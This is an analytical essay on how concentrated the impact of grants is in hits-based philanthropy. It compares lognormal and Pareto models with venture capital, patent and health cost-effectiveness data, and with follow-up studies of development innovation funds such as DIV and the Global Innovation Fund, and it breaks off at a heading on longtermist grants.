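# How heavy-tailed is the impact of grants in hits-based philanthropy

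## What hits-based giving claims, and what "heavy-tailed" means

Hits-based giving is philanthropy in which a funder chooses grants by expected value, the probability-weighted average of what each grant might achieve, and accepts that most may fail as long as a few succeed on a very large scale. A hit is a grant whose impact is many times that of the typical grant in the same portfolio. The name comes from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The approach depends on the claim that a small fraction of grants does a large fraction of the good. The sizes of these fractions affect how many grants a funder should make and how to judge a funder whose last thirty grants achieved nothing.

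Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of GiveWell, an organisation that looks for charities with strong evidence of saving or improving lives cheaply. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put its giving to date at $7 billion and its likely giving for 2026 at $2 billion. Much of this giving is not hits-based. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the funder's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations, such as mosquito nets and vaccination outreach, at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028.

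Two smaller funders work on similar premises. Both are longtermist, meaning they aim mainly to improve the long-run future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for work on global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counted more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total (an average of about $43,000). EA Funds has now closed the fund and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant recommendations for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who co-founded Skype.

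### The claim in 2016 and now

In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Karnofsky described the risk of failure Open Philanthropy would accept and, separately, guessed at the results. The funder was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for "a large share of the total impact" of high-risk philanthropy and compensate for many failures. He gave no figure for that share, though later in the essay he wrote that he expected the very best projects to produce "much (or most)" of the impact.

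The 90% is therefore the risk of failure that the funder would accept in a single grant, not a forecast of how many grants in the portfolio will fail. In the essay, a project fails if it falls short of its goals, but a project that does so can still do some good. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a stricter version, in which 90% of grants have zero impact. The best tenth of grants then account for all of the impact by definition, whereas on Karnofsky's wording they might account for 95% of it, or 60%.

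Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Hits-Based Giving*, is milder than the 2016 essay and uses the 90% figure only in a worked example. The funder now expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. This adds a broad middle, whereas the 2016 essay described mostly hits and failures. "Disproportionate" is also a weaker word than "large". If the best tenth of grants did a fifth of the good, their share would be disproportionate, but hardly anyone would call that a hits business.

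The change fits what chief executive Alexander Berger wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review shortly after the renaming. He had once expected the most cost-effective grants to form a barbell, with well-studied health programmes at one end and long shots at the other. He now thinks high-impact grants turn up anywhere on the risk spectrum, and cites policy advocacy and scientific research as examples from the middle.

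### Why philanthropists in particular might take long shots

Karnofsky gave three reasons to think that a funder who maximises expected value will often make risky grants. The history of philanthropy contains a few enormous successes, some for-profit investors get most of their returns from a few investments, and philanthropists have a comparative advantage in long shots.

The argument from comparative advantage is that philanthropists can fund long shots that governments and investors avoid, even though governments and investors usually have more money than even a major philanthropist. A government has to justify its spending to voters and a company has to satisfy its shareholders, and both pressures favour projects that a wide audience can understand and that pay off fairly soon. A philanthropist under neither pressure can fund an idea decades before it is useful, continue through a run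 of failures, and back work whose importance only a specialist would see. If other funders avoid long shots for reasons unrelated to their merit, some good ones should still need funding.

Coefficient Giving (2025), in announcing its new name, went further into where such gaps come from:

- Poor people abroad and farmed animals have little or no buying power and no vote in rich countries, so companies and politicians have little reason to serve them.
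- Early-stage research spreads its benefits so widely that hardly any firm can profit from them, and even a large country captures only a small part of what its research spending does for the world.
- Companies competing in AI or biotechnology collect the rewards of moving fast while much of the risk falls on other people, so they underinvest in safety.

Berger told Smith that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument behind them but lack both a market and the support of most voters.

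This is a good argument for funding neglected things but a weaker one for expecting hits, because many neglected things are safe bets. Mosquito nets for children in Nigeria, for example, help people who lack votes and buying power, and researchers have measured the nets' effects. The argument also doesn't show that the winners among the long shots are hundreds of times bigger than the rest. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that philanthropists' freedom has a drawback too. A company that makes no profit eventually shuts down, but philanthropists face no comparable pressure to put their money to better uses.

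### Heavy tails in numbers

"A large share" can be measured by the top share, which is the fraction of a portfolio's total impact that comes from the best 1% or 10% of its grants. For most everyday quantities, the top share is small. The tallest 10% of adults, for example, account for about 11% of total height. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough and large enough to make up much of the total. Two families of heavy-tailed distribution are relevant here.

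A quantity is lognormally distributed if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together, as they might for a research grant, where impact depends on the chance that the science works, the number of people it reaches and the benefit to each. Sigma, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, measures the spread. With sigma at 2, moving up one standard deviation multiplies impact by about 7.4, and moving up two multiplies it by about 55. Two is a plausible value to try. In *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, Open Philanthropy looked at five published lists of cost-effectiveness estimates for health and social programmes and found that moving up one standard deviation multiplied cost-effectiveness by roughly five to ten (a sigma of about 1.6 to 2.3), but warned that errors in the estimates probably inflate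 this figure.

In a Pareto distribution, or power law, the chance that a grant's impact exceeds x is (m/x)^alpha, where m is the smallest possible impact, x is larger than m, and alpha is a fixed positive number. If alpha is 2, grants that exceed ten times a given impact are a hundred times as rare as grants that exceed the impact itself. If alpha is 1, they are only ten times as rare, so a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. This ratio is the same at every level of impact, whereas in a lognormal distribution each further tenfold increase in impact reduces the chance by a larger factor than the one before.

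Both families have a short formula for the share of the total held by the top fraction p of grants:

- Pareto, with alpha above 1: p^(1 − 1/alpha)
- Lognormal: Phi(sigma − z)

In the lognormal formula, Phi is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the normal quantile at 1 − p, which is 1.28 for the top 10% and 2.33 for the top 1%. The formula is simple because weighting each grant by its impact shifts the normal distribution of log impact to the right by sigma standard deviations without changing its shape. The Pareto formula divides the total impact of grants above the cut-off m × p^(−1/alpha) by the total impact of all grants. If alpha is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the share is undefined.

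For a lognormal with sigma 2, the top tenth holds Phi(2 − 1.28) = Phi(0.72), or about 76% of the total, and the top hundredth holds Phi(−0.33), or about 37%. For a Pareto with alpha 1.11, the top tenth holds 0.1^0.099, or about 80%, and the top hundredth holds 0.01^0.099, or about 63%. The table also includes the top thousandth and a lognormal with a much smaller sigma.

| Share of total impact held by | Lognormal, sigma 0.5 | Lognormal, sigma 2 | Pareto, alpha 1.11 |
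|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of grants | 22% | 76% | 80% |
| Best 1% of grants | 3% | 37% | 63% |
| Best 0.1% of grants | 0.5% | 14% | 50% |

Under the usual mathematical definition, a tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A lognormal with sigma 0.5 meets this definition, even though the top tenth of outcomes make up only about a fifth of the total. So calling the impact of grants "heavy-tailed" or "lognormal" conveys very little about how concentrated it is without a value for sigma.

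The other two columns give similar shares of the total impact to the top 10% of grants but very different shares to the top 1%. In a portfolio the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's, the top 1% is about eight grants, which account for a bit more than a third of the impact under the lognormal and nearly two thirds under the Pareto. The difference affects how much a funder loses by missing the best grants. Under the lognormal, the grants ranked between the top 1% and the top 10% account for 39% of the total, so a funder who never makes one of the very best grants can still do well. Under the Pareto, those same grants account for only about a sixth.

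It would be hard to tell which curve is right by counting outcomes. Half of the Pareto's total comes from the top 0.1% of outcomes, and a portfolio of 820 grants has a 44% chance of containing none of them. Two funders whose grants follow the same distribution could have very different records by luck, and the typical record would make the tail look lighter than it is.

Real portfolios can also include grants that achieve nothing or do harm, which neither curve allows for. Adding many grants with zero impact to the model raises the share of impact that comes from the top few percent of grants. Harmful grants reduce the total, so the best grants can account for more than 100% of it.

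### Realised and expected impact

Any of these percentages could describe either realised impact or expected impact. Realised impact is what a grant turned out to achieve, which is known only afterwards, if at all. Expected impact is the average across possible outcomes, which a funder works out before making the grant. Grants with the same expected impact can have very different realised impacts. In an example of Karnofsky's, one $1 million grant would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while another of the same size has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each has an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and Open Philanthropy would see them as equally promising.

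Now suppose a funder makes a hundred of the risky grants. They all have the same expected impact, so any ten account for 10% of the expected total. Some years later, about ten have succeeded, each preventing 5,000 deaths, and those ten account for all of the actual impact. A hundred of the safe grants would have prevented the same 50,000 deaths, spread evenly across the grants.

At a 2017 event, Karnofsky described this kind of portfolio as ten bets, nine of which may fail, with no way of knowing beforehand which one will succeed (transcript in GiveWell 2017). If each bet has an independent 10% chance of success, all ten fail about 35% of the time, so a funder working this way needs either many bets or a lot of patience.

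Expected impact can be uneven as well. Open Philanthropy gathered the rough estimates its staff had made before awarding 33 of its larger grants in scientific research and US policy, which totalled $73 million. Staff had estimated that every grant would produce at least $100 of benefit per dollar spent, valued as income to an average American. Only eight grants reached $1,000 per dollar, and one of them, to the gene-drive research project Target Malaria, made up more than half of the roughly $32 million that went to those eight. Open Philanthropy thought the estimates were too optimistic overall. It also thought that "just one or two" hits might carry the whole portfolio, but this is a prediction about realised impact, which even perfect estimates of expected impact would not show.

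A count of outcomes mixes unevenness from luck with unevenness in expected impact, and the two call for different behaviour. If luck makes the difference, a funder should spread its money over many equally good chances and spend little effort on telling them apart. If the proposals differed from the start in ways an investigator can see, careful selection is worthwhile. In the lognormal case the two are easy to separate, because the squares of their sigmas add. A realised sigma of 2 could consist of a sigma of 1 in expected impact and a sigma of about 1.7 in luck. Even if a funder judged expected impact perfectly, the tenth of proposals it ranked highest would then account for 39% of the total impact, while the tenth that turned out best would account for 76%.

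## What history, investing, inventions and health data suggest

Hardly any funders have measured what all their grants achieved, so the case for heavy tails in philanthropy rests mostly on indirect evidence. Supporters of hits-based giving point to famous philanthropic successes, venture capital returns, profits from inventions and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. Only the famous successes are examples of grants, and their impact isn't quantified.

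### Famous successes

In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky cited the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill. From the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research in Mexico, which produced high-yielding wheat and helped start a large rise in harvests across Asia and Latin America. Katharine McCormick, an American heiress, paid for most of the early research on the pill. Another common example is the polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed with money from a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis.

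These cases show that hits exist, and that a single one can outweigh many failures. But people remember them because they worked. To estimate how much of the total impact came from the top grants, someone would have to find out what else the same funders paid for and what came of it. Not all of the cases fit the theory well, either. McCormick backed one line of research rather than a portfolio of long shots. The polio charity raised its money from millions of small donors who were frightened of the disease, so it is a poor example of a philanthropist funding what the public ignores.

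In *How many hits does hits based giving get* (2016), Peter Wildeford, a researcher who later co-founded the think tank Rethink Priorities, offered $1,500 for a satisfactory answer to the title question. One suggested method was to take the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, add up the good done by their biggest hits, and divide it by everything the foundations had spent. Wildeford would have been "pretty convinced" by hits-based giving if the hits alone made that total spending as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households.

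A volunteer came forward, and in March 2017 Wildeford and a collaborator raised the fee to $2,000 and drew up a more detailed plan. They planned to sort the twenty largest foreign aid funders into more hits-based and more evidence-based groups, then compare the five biggest in each. From each funder's ten largest grants, the volunteer would pick the two that looked best and two that looked average, and the judges would rate all forty without knowing which funder had made them. The project had ended by August because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that existed usually began after 2000.

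Even with good records, the detailed plan could not have measured the top grants' share of total impact, because it covered only the largest grants and deliberately selected likely winners. The simpler plan would have shown whether the hits made up for the misses, which is arguably what a funder most needs to know.

### Venture capital

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and, unlike philanthropists, eventually learn what each bet was worth. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, used a commercial database to follow US start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. Many exit values were missing, so the researchers had to assume some. For example, they valued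 acquisitions with no reported value at 1.5 times cost, and companies that had gone three years without new funding at a quarter of cost. A wide range of other assumptions gave similar results.

Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, has records of just over 7,000 deals made since 1985. Dixon (2015) reported in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* that about 6% of the deals, which took 4.5% of the money, generated about 60% of the returns. A dollar in one of those deals therefore returned roughly thirty times as much as a dollar in the rest. Evans wrote in *In praise of failure* that these deals each returned at least ten times the money invested, and that around half of all deals lost money.

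The best funds in the Horsley Bridge data lost money on more of their deals than good funds did, but made up for it with bigger hits. In funds that returned more than five times their money overall, deals that returned more than tenfold averaged 64 times the investment, compared with 27 times in funds that returned three to five times. This supports Karnofsky's view that a funder's failure rate is a bad measure of its quality.

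If the best 6% of deals account for 50% to 60% of the returns, the top-share formulas give a lognormal sigma of about 1.6 to 1.8, or a Pareto alpha of about 1.3 to 1.2. The best tenth of deals would then account for about 57% to 70% of the returns. That is very concentrated, but less so than a lognormal with sigma 2 or a Pareto with alpha 1.11.

Some investors use a much heavier tail. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) suggests a power law that corresponds to an alpha of 1.05, which would give the best 6% of deals about 87% of the returns. Most of the difference between this and the Horsley Bridge figure comes from returns that no investor has ever had. The curve has no upper limit, but the paper puts the largest venture returns of the past two decades at between 50 and 1,000 times the investment. If the curve stops at 1,000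 times, the share of the best 6% drops to a little over 60%, close to Horsley Bridge's. A longtermist funder might put the limit on a grant's impact far higher, but no record of past outcomes could confirm that limit.

The most obvious reason to be careful about applying these figures to grants is that nobody buys a finished grant, so there is no price to show which ones succeeded. Venture firms use early results to decide where to put the rest of their money. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Now suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth on average $890 more than it costs, so the experiment is worth running if it costs less than $89. A foundation can also start small and renew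 the grants that go well, but without sales or share prices it is harder to tell which ones those are.

Profit also makes successful companies grow. A start-up with a good product earns money and attracts investors, while a charity with a good programme stays small unless donors notice. Wildeford listed the weaker incentives of non-profits as a reason to doubt the analogy. They might make the biggest philanthropic successes smaller than the biggest commercial ones. But an investor's returns leave out what customers and the wider public gain, so the social value of a hit could be much larger than its price. It is also unclear whether the investors with the best records chose better. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) found that venture portfolios look much like random picks from the same years, sectors and regions.

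### Inventions

Research grants are probably more like inventions than like start-ups in general. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The most valuable tenth of each set captured between 48% and 93% of its total returns, which corresponds to an alpha of about 1.47 to 1.03, or a sigma of about 1.2 to 2.8. A companion paper, *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000), gives the share for each set. The table lists these shares with the sigma that would produce each one.

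| Data set | Cases | Share of best 10% | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent royalties at six US universities, 1991–94 | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 2.7–2.8 |
| German inventions, patents kept to full term | 772 | 88% | 2.5 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 2.3 |
| US inventions, German patents kept to full term | 222 | 81–85% | 2.2–2.3 |
| Venture-backed companies after listing on the stock market | 110 | 62% | 1.6 |
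| Start-ups recorded by Venture Economics | 383 | 62% | 1.6 |
| Start-ups recorded by Horsley Keogh | 670 | 59% | 1.5 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.4 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.2 |

Three of the eight sets (counting the drugs as one) consist of venture-backed companies, so they largely repeat the evidence from venture capital. The drugs have the lowest shares partly because the data cover only drugs that reached the market, not compounds that failed in trials. Similarly, the two sets of full-term patents include only inventions whose owners thought them worth 18 years of renewal fees. Adding the failures would raise the top shares. A funder's portfolio includes its failures, so 48% is probably too low for a portfolio of drug research grants.

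How unequal outcomes look also depends on when they are measured. Scherer and colleagues imagined putting $1,000 into each of 110 high-technology companies that listed between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the total had grown to about $535,000, and three companies (Adobe, Amgen and Concord Computing) made up 39% of it. The gaps between companies had widened steadily, and among those that survived, the fitted alpha fell from 0.96 in 1987 to 0.47 in 1995. A funder who reviews its grants after two or three years may therefore find their impact much more equal than it will eventually be. Missing a single company can also distort the count, as when the researchers' first search missed Microsoft, whose $1,000 would have become about $130,000 and added nearly a quarter to the total.

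A high failure rate does not explain concentration on this scale. Scherer and colleagues took success rates from an older study of research projects at 16 large corporations, where 57% of projects worked technically, 65% of those reached the market and 74% of those made an adequate return. Together, these give a success rate of 27%. If all successes were equally large, the best tenth of projects would account for 37% of the total (10 divided by 27). In a simulation where firms had different odds but the same potential profit, the best tenth got only 24%. The best tenth can reach 80% or 90% only if successes differ enormously in size. A funder with many failures therefore can't assume that it also has a few enormous successes.

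Scherer and Harhoff also found that the average return still varies widely even across a large number of projects. With a lognormal of sigma 2, the standard deviation of a single project's return is about seven times the mean. Across 100 independent projects, the standard deviation of the average return is still 73% of the mean, and across 820, the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's portfolio, it is 26%. With a sigma of 2.8, it is about 176% even for 820 projects. In a Pareto distribution with alpha below 2, the standard deviation is infinite, and with alpha below 1, the average never converges, however many projects there are.

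All of these figures count money that went to the owners, and so leave out the wider benefits for which philanthropists fund research.

### Health interventions

Cost-effectiveness estimates in global health at least measure something philanthropists want. The third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health spending in poorer countries, estimates how many disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) each of 93 interventions prevents per dollar. A Pareto distribution with alpha 1.11 fits these estimates well. If a funder spent equally on every intervention, the best tenth would do about 80% of the good.

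A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve, gave a p-value of 0.79. This means that 79% of random samples from the Pareto would fit it worse than the real estimates do. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* had already described some cost-effectiveness data as close to a power law. But a lognormal also fits the 93 estimates well, so the high p-value is not strong evidence for a power law over a lognormal.

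Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) explain in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that a high p-value means only that the test failed to reject the power law, and another curve might fit as well or better. They ran the test on artificial samples from a power law, a lognormal with sigma 2 and an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed. With 100 observations or fewer, the average p-value was too high to reject a power law for any of the three, and the health data have 93 observations.

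A better approach is to calculate how likely the data would be under each curve and compare the results, but even this often fails to distinguish the two. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, including city populations and citations to scientific papers. They could rule out a lognormal in only one, the sizes of web downloads at a research laboratory, and a power law didn't fit that one either.

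Researchers who have compared the fit of lognormal and Pareto curves to data on inventions have usually found that the lognormal fits better. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer, 1997) found this for the value of full-term German patents. *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) came to a similar conclusion about university royalties, drugs and start-ups.

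The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters most for outcomes rarer than any in the data. SoGive's *Unravelling the Mystery of Distributions of Impact* describes a calculation in which both curves fit the data up to the 99th percentile, but at the 99.9th percentile the power law predicts a value 189 times as large as the lognormal. The gap depends heavily on the power law's alpha. With an alpha of 1.11, the same method gives a factor of about 18, which is still enough to change how long a funder should keep looking for a better option than its current best.

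Errors in the estimates make the tail look heavier than it is. In simulations with random errors of sigma 0.5, a true alpha of 1.15 typically looked like 1.11. With errors of sigma 1, a true alpha of 1.8 typically looked like 1.11 too, and if alpha were 1.8, the best tenth of interventions would account for only 36% of the good.

The larger problem is that the health data cover 93 types of intervention, not grants. Many are options that no funder interested in cost-effectiveness would choose, and including them makes the best look more exceptional. Suppose a funder considers only the best tenth and spreads its money evenly over those. If cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution, the best tenth of this shortlist still does about 80% of the good, because the upper part of a Pareto has the same shape as the whole. If it follows a lognormal with a sigma of 2, the best tenth does 76% of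 the good across all the interventions but about 49% within the shortlist. I would guess from the patents that the lognormal is closer to the truth, in which case a selective funder's grants should differ less in expected impact than the health data suggest.

Actual impact could still be more uneven than the health figures, because these are averages for each type of programme and leave out the luck of individual projects.

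### Sharing the credit

Every figure so far depends on crediting each result to one project. Weiler disputes this in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (2024). A polio vaccine does little good until governments, companies and health workers distribute it and parents accept it. Its inventors also depended on the people who taught, funded and influenced them. If all these people share the credit, Weiler argues, no single person or organisation is likely to have hundreds of times the impact of another. Weiler also worries that talk of power laws leads people to undervalue teaching, nursing or voting, though that could be true whatever the distribution.

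Jeff Kaufman replied by asking about two people in otherwise neutral jobs, one who gives $100,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities and one who gives $1,000. Weiler agreed that the first has 100 times the impact, and soon softened the original conclusion to say that counterfactual impact (the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it) may follow a power law in some kinds of decision. Weiler still thinks that counting everyone's contribution makes the distribution considerably flatter.

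The two donors in Kaufman's example differ enormously in impact, but only because one gives much more. Their impact per dollar is the same, so the example doesn't support heavy tails among grants of similar size. For a funder deciding where to send its next million dollars, counterfactual impact is the right measure, and the number of other contributors matters only if it changes what the money adds.

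Shared credit matters more when someone adds up past results, since several funders could each claim full credit for the same vaccine. But if every grant deserves a third of the credit for its results, dividing the credit doesn't change the top grants' share of total impact. That share falls only if big successes have more contributors than small ones. This seems plausible for something like the polio vaccine, but none of the data on investments, inventions or health programmes can be used to test it.

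## What has been found when grants were followed up

Wildeford's study failed for lack of records, but a few publicly backed funds that pay for new products and services in poor countries have kept such records. Their staff have counted how many people each grant eventually reached and, for some grants, put a dollar value on the benefits. Longtermist funders have published much less.

### Development Innovation Ventures

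Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) was a small fund inside the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid until the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025. The fund took proposals from any sector and paid in stages: up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a test and up to $15 million to expand something that worked. Between 2010 and 2012 it made 43 awards to 41 innovations, ranging from solar lighting to report cards on politicians.

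In a Nobel Prize lecture, Michael Kremer (2019), an economist who co-founded DIV, reported that the 41 innovations had reached 56 million direct users by the end of 2018. The top nine accounted for more than 95% of those users. A lognormal distribution with a sigma of about 2.4 would produce that share, and the top tenth of innovations would then account for about 87% of users. Kremer found that a power law roughly fits the top quartile, but those ten innovations are far too few to rule out a lognormal.

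The number of users is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. DIV's largest award, $7.4 million for chlorine dispensers at village water sources, was 38% of the award money. In a later count, dispenser users made up about 2% of the people reached, but clean water can save a child's life. Stickers that urge Kenyan minibus passengers to speak up against reckless driving also reached more than a million people, yet DIV's share of their benefits was $2.6 million.

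### A floor under the returns

Kremer and three colleagues also asked whether the whole portfolio had been worth its cost. Nine innovations had reached more than a million people, and five of those had good enough data to value: the dispensers, the stickers, cheap reading glasses, digital attendance monitoring and software for community health workers. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each of the five, multiply the number of people reached each year by the estimated benefit per person, after operating costs.
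2. Credit DIV with a fraction of that benefit equal to its share of the money invested in developing the innovation.
3. Discount the credited benefits to a common year and add them up.
4. Divide the sum by the discounted cost of all 41 innovations, including administration.

For example, the glasses raised tea pickers' productivity by 22% in a trial. In *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, Kremer (2023) cautiously assumed a gain of 11% and applied it to 6.8 million pairs distributed in 43 countries. DIV had put in $430,000, or 5% of the innovation investment, so Kremer gave it 5% of the credit, worth $31.8 million.

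By 2019 the five innovations had produced $281 million in credited benefits, while the entire portfolio had cost $16 million, a ratio of about 17 to 1. An earlier version of the analysis, which valued four innovations, found a ratio of 5 to 1. The true ratio is at least 17 to 1 if the five estimates are right, the other 36 innovations did no net harm, and none of the 41 does net harm later. Even if the estimates were ten times too high, the benefits would still exceed the portfolio's cost. This answers the simpler of Wildeford's questions, whether a funder's hits make up for its misses.

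The estimates have weaknesses. Many people who bought the glasses presumably don't pick tea, and may have gained more or less than 11%. Crediting DIV by its share of the investment avoids double counting when several funders add up their results but, as Kremer notes, doesn't show what would have happened without DIV. Kremer was also the fund's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations, including the dispensers. He disclosed both roles.

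The method can't show what share of the total benefit came from the top five innovations, because nobody valued the other 36. If those 36 achieved nothing, the five account for all of the benefit and the true ratio is about 17. If the 36 produced another $281 million, the five account for half and the ratio is about 35. The lower bound is correct in both cases. Four of the unvalued innovations had each reached more than a million people. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* also points out that the benefits of some projects, such as those on democracy and governance, are hard to price.

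Kremer and Esther Duflo nevertheless wrote in *Throwing good money after good*, a Gulf Times article, that "a handful of 'superstar' innovations account for most of the benefits". That is plausible, given how unevenly the users are spread, but the lower bound doesn't establish it. The five valued innovations do differ a great deal. The glasses and the stickers account for about 12% of the $281 million, and the other three for roughly $247 million.

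In February 2026 former leaders of DIV relaunched it as an independent charity, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two private donors. Fortune reported that one is anonymous and the other is Coefficient Giving, which had already given DIV $45 million while it was part of USAID. The DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026) puts the return at $39 of social value for every dollar invested. On its website, the DIV Fund calls this an updated estimate and says more than 200 million people have benefited, but doesn't break down either figure by innovation. Because the money for an old portfolio is already spent, its ratio should rise as its successes keep spreading, so a higher figure need not mean that the fund has found new hits. Kremer is the new charity's scientific director, and Sasha Gallant, who co-wrote the 17-to-1 analysis, is its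 chief executive.

### One grant with nearly all the value

Evidence from Securing Water for Food, a programme that USAID ran with the Swedish, Dutch and South African governments, comes closer to showing how concentrated the benefits are. The programme awarded $29.2 million to 40 enterprises that help farmers grow more with less water. In *The Economic Benefits of Supporting Private Social Enterprise*, McMahan and Usmani (2022) estimated the economic value of 16 of these enterprises, to which they attribute 98% of the programme's impact.

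The 16 enterprises were expected to add $1.1 billion to their countries' economies over nine years, and 97% of this was expected to come from Ignitia, a company that sends weather forecasts to farmers in Ghana by text message. The other 15 were expected to add about $33 million in total, roughly the $34 million that the whole programme cost. At the other extreme, the estimate for a project that grows mushrooms in greenhouses in Mozambique was $32.

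The $1.1 billion is a rough figure. Six of the nine years it covers are projections, and because the programme had no baseline survey, the researchers relied partly on farmers' memories of past harvests. Nine of the 16 enterprises supplied their own data. Ignitia's forecasts supposedly raised crop yields by 22%, whereas Kremer cites a review of phone-based farming advice that found gains of about 4%. Forecasts might be more useful than advice, but a fivefold gap is reason to doubt the 22%. Even if Ignitia's true value were a fifth of the estimate, it would still account for about 87% of the value of the 16.

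Some of the unevenness comes from the size of the grants. Three enterprises received about five times as much as the others and reached 90% of the households. Ignitia alone reached about two thirds of the households, so it must have been one of the three, but its grant was at most $2.5 million, less than 9% of the money awarded. If these estimates are roughly right, the benefits in this portfolio were more concentrated than in any of the data on inventions. But this is only one portfolio, and it may have attracted attention because of its one huge success.

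### Who gets the credit

The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applies Kremer's method to the fund, which invests in early-stage innovations for poor people in developing countries. The fund's staff valued five of its fastest-growing innovations, out of 38 it had backed between 2015 and 2018. By 2022 the five had produced $1.68 billion in net benefits, of which the fund credited itself with $582 million. After discounting, the fund's share is about five times the cost of all 38.

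The table gives each innovation's benefits and the portion the fund credited to itself. One Acre Fund supplies small farmers with credit, seed and advice. Development Media International broadcasts radio messages about family planning. Educational Initiatives and Lively Minds work on children's education, and Paga is a mobile payments company.

| Innovation | Total benefit, $m | Share of the five | Credited to the fund, $m | Share of the five | Credited benefit per dollar |
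|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Acre Fund | 710 | 42% | 71 | 12% | $4 |
| Development Media International | 526 | 31% | 343 | 59% | $128 |
| Educational Initiatives | 188 | 11% | 47 | 8% | $19 |
| Paga | 157 | 9% | 61 | 10% | $3 |
| Lively Minds | 99 | 6% | 61 | 10% | $13 |

One Acre Fund has the largest total benefit of the five, but it has much less credited benefit than Development Media International, and only Paga has a lower return per dollar invested. Educational Initiatives has the smallest credited benefit but the second-highest return per dollar.

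The order changes because the fund took 65% of the credit for the radio messages and only 10% for One Acre Fund. Where it could identify the cost of developing an innovation, it took credit in proportion to its share of that cost. Where it couldn't, but the innovation would probably have failed or struggled without a particular round of funding, it took credit in proportion to its share of that round. For One Acre Fund, it counted only the specific components it had paid for. The fund suspects this gives it too little credit, because One Acre Fund says the investment encouraged other donors to give.

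The Global Innovation Fund accepts that there is "no unique, correct way to allocate credit". If it had claimed 65% of One Acre Fund's benefits too, its share from that investment would be about $460 million, putting it at the top of both lists. A funder trying to learn from its biggest successes could therefore draw opposite lessons from the same results, depending on how it allocates credit.

These figures also bear on Weiler's argument that sharing the credit makes impact more equal. One Acre Fund fits the argument, since it is the largest success and the funder claims the smallest fraction of the credit for it. But the funder claims the biggest fraction for the second-largest success, so dividing the credit raises the largest share held by any one investment from 42% to 59%. Five cases are enough to show that sharing credit can make a portfolio look more concentrated, but not that it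 usually does.

These shares also depend on the value placed on a life, because most of the benefit of the radio messages comes from preventing maternal deaths, while One Acre Fund's comes from farm profits. Halving the value of a life would reduce Development Media International's share of the credited benefits from 59% to roughly 40%. None of these percentages is a share of the whole portfolio's benefits, because the other 33 innovations have no estimates.

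The Global Innovation Fund's more recent figures are totals. It reported in *Introducing our 2025 Impact Report* (July 2026) that the innovations it has backed had reached 138 million people, including 64 million in 2025 alone, and that each dollar invested had produced about $9 of social value. Its *2025 Impact Report* adds that more than 40% of its investments have scaled up successfully and another 22% have partly scaled up or are on track to. The fund's website attributes $3.35 billion in net social value to five investments. That is twice the 2023 total for five, but without a breakdown the figure doesn't show whether one investment produced far more than the others.

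### Longtermist grants

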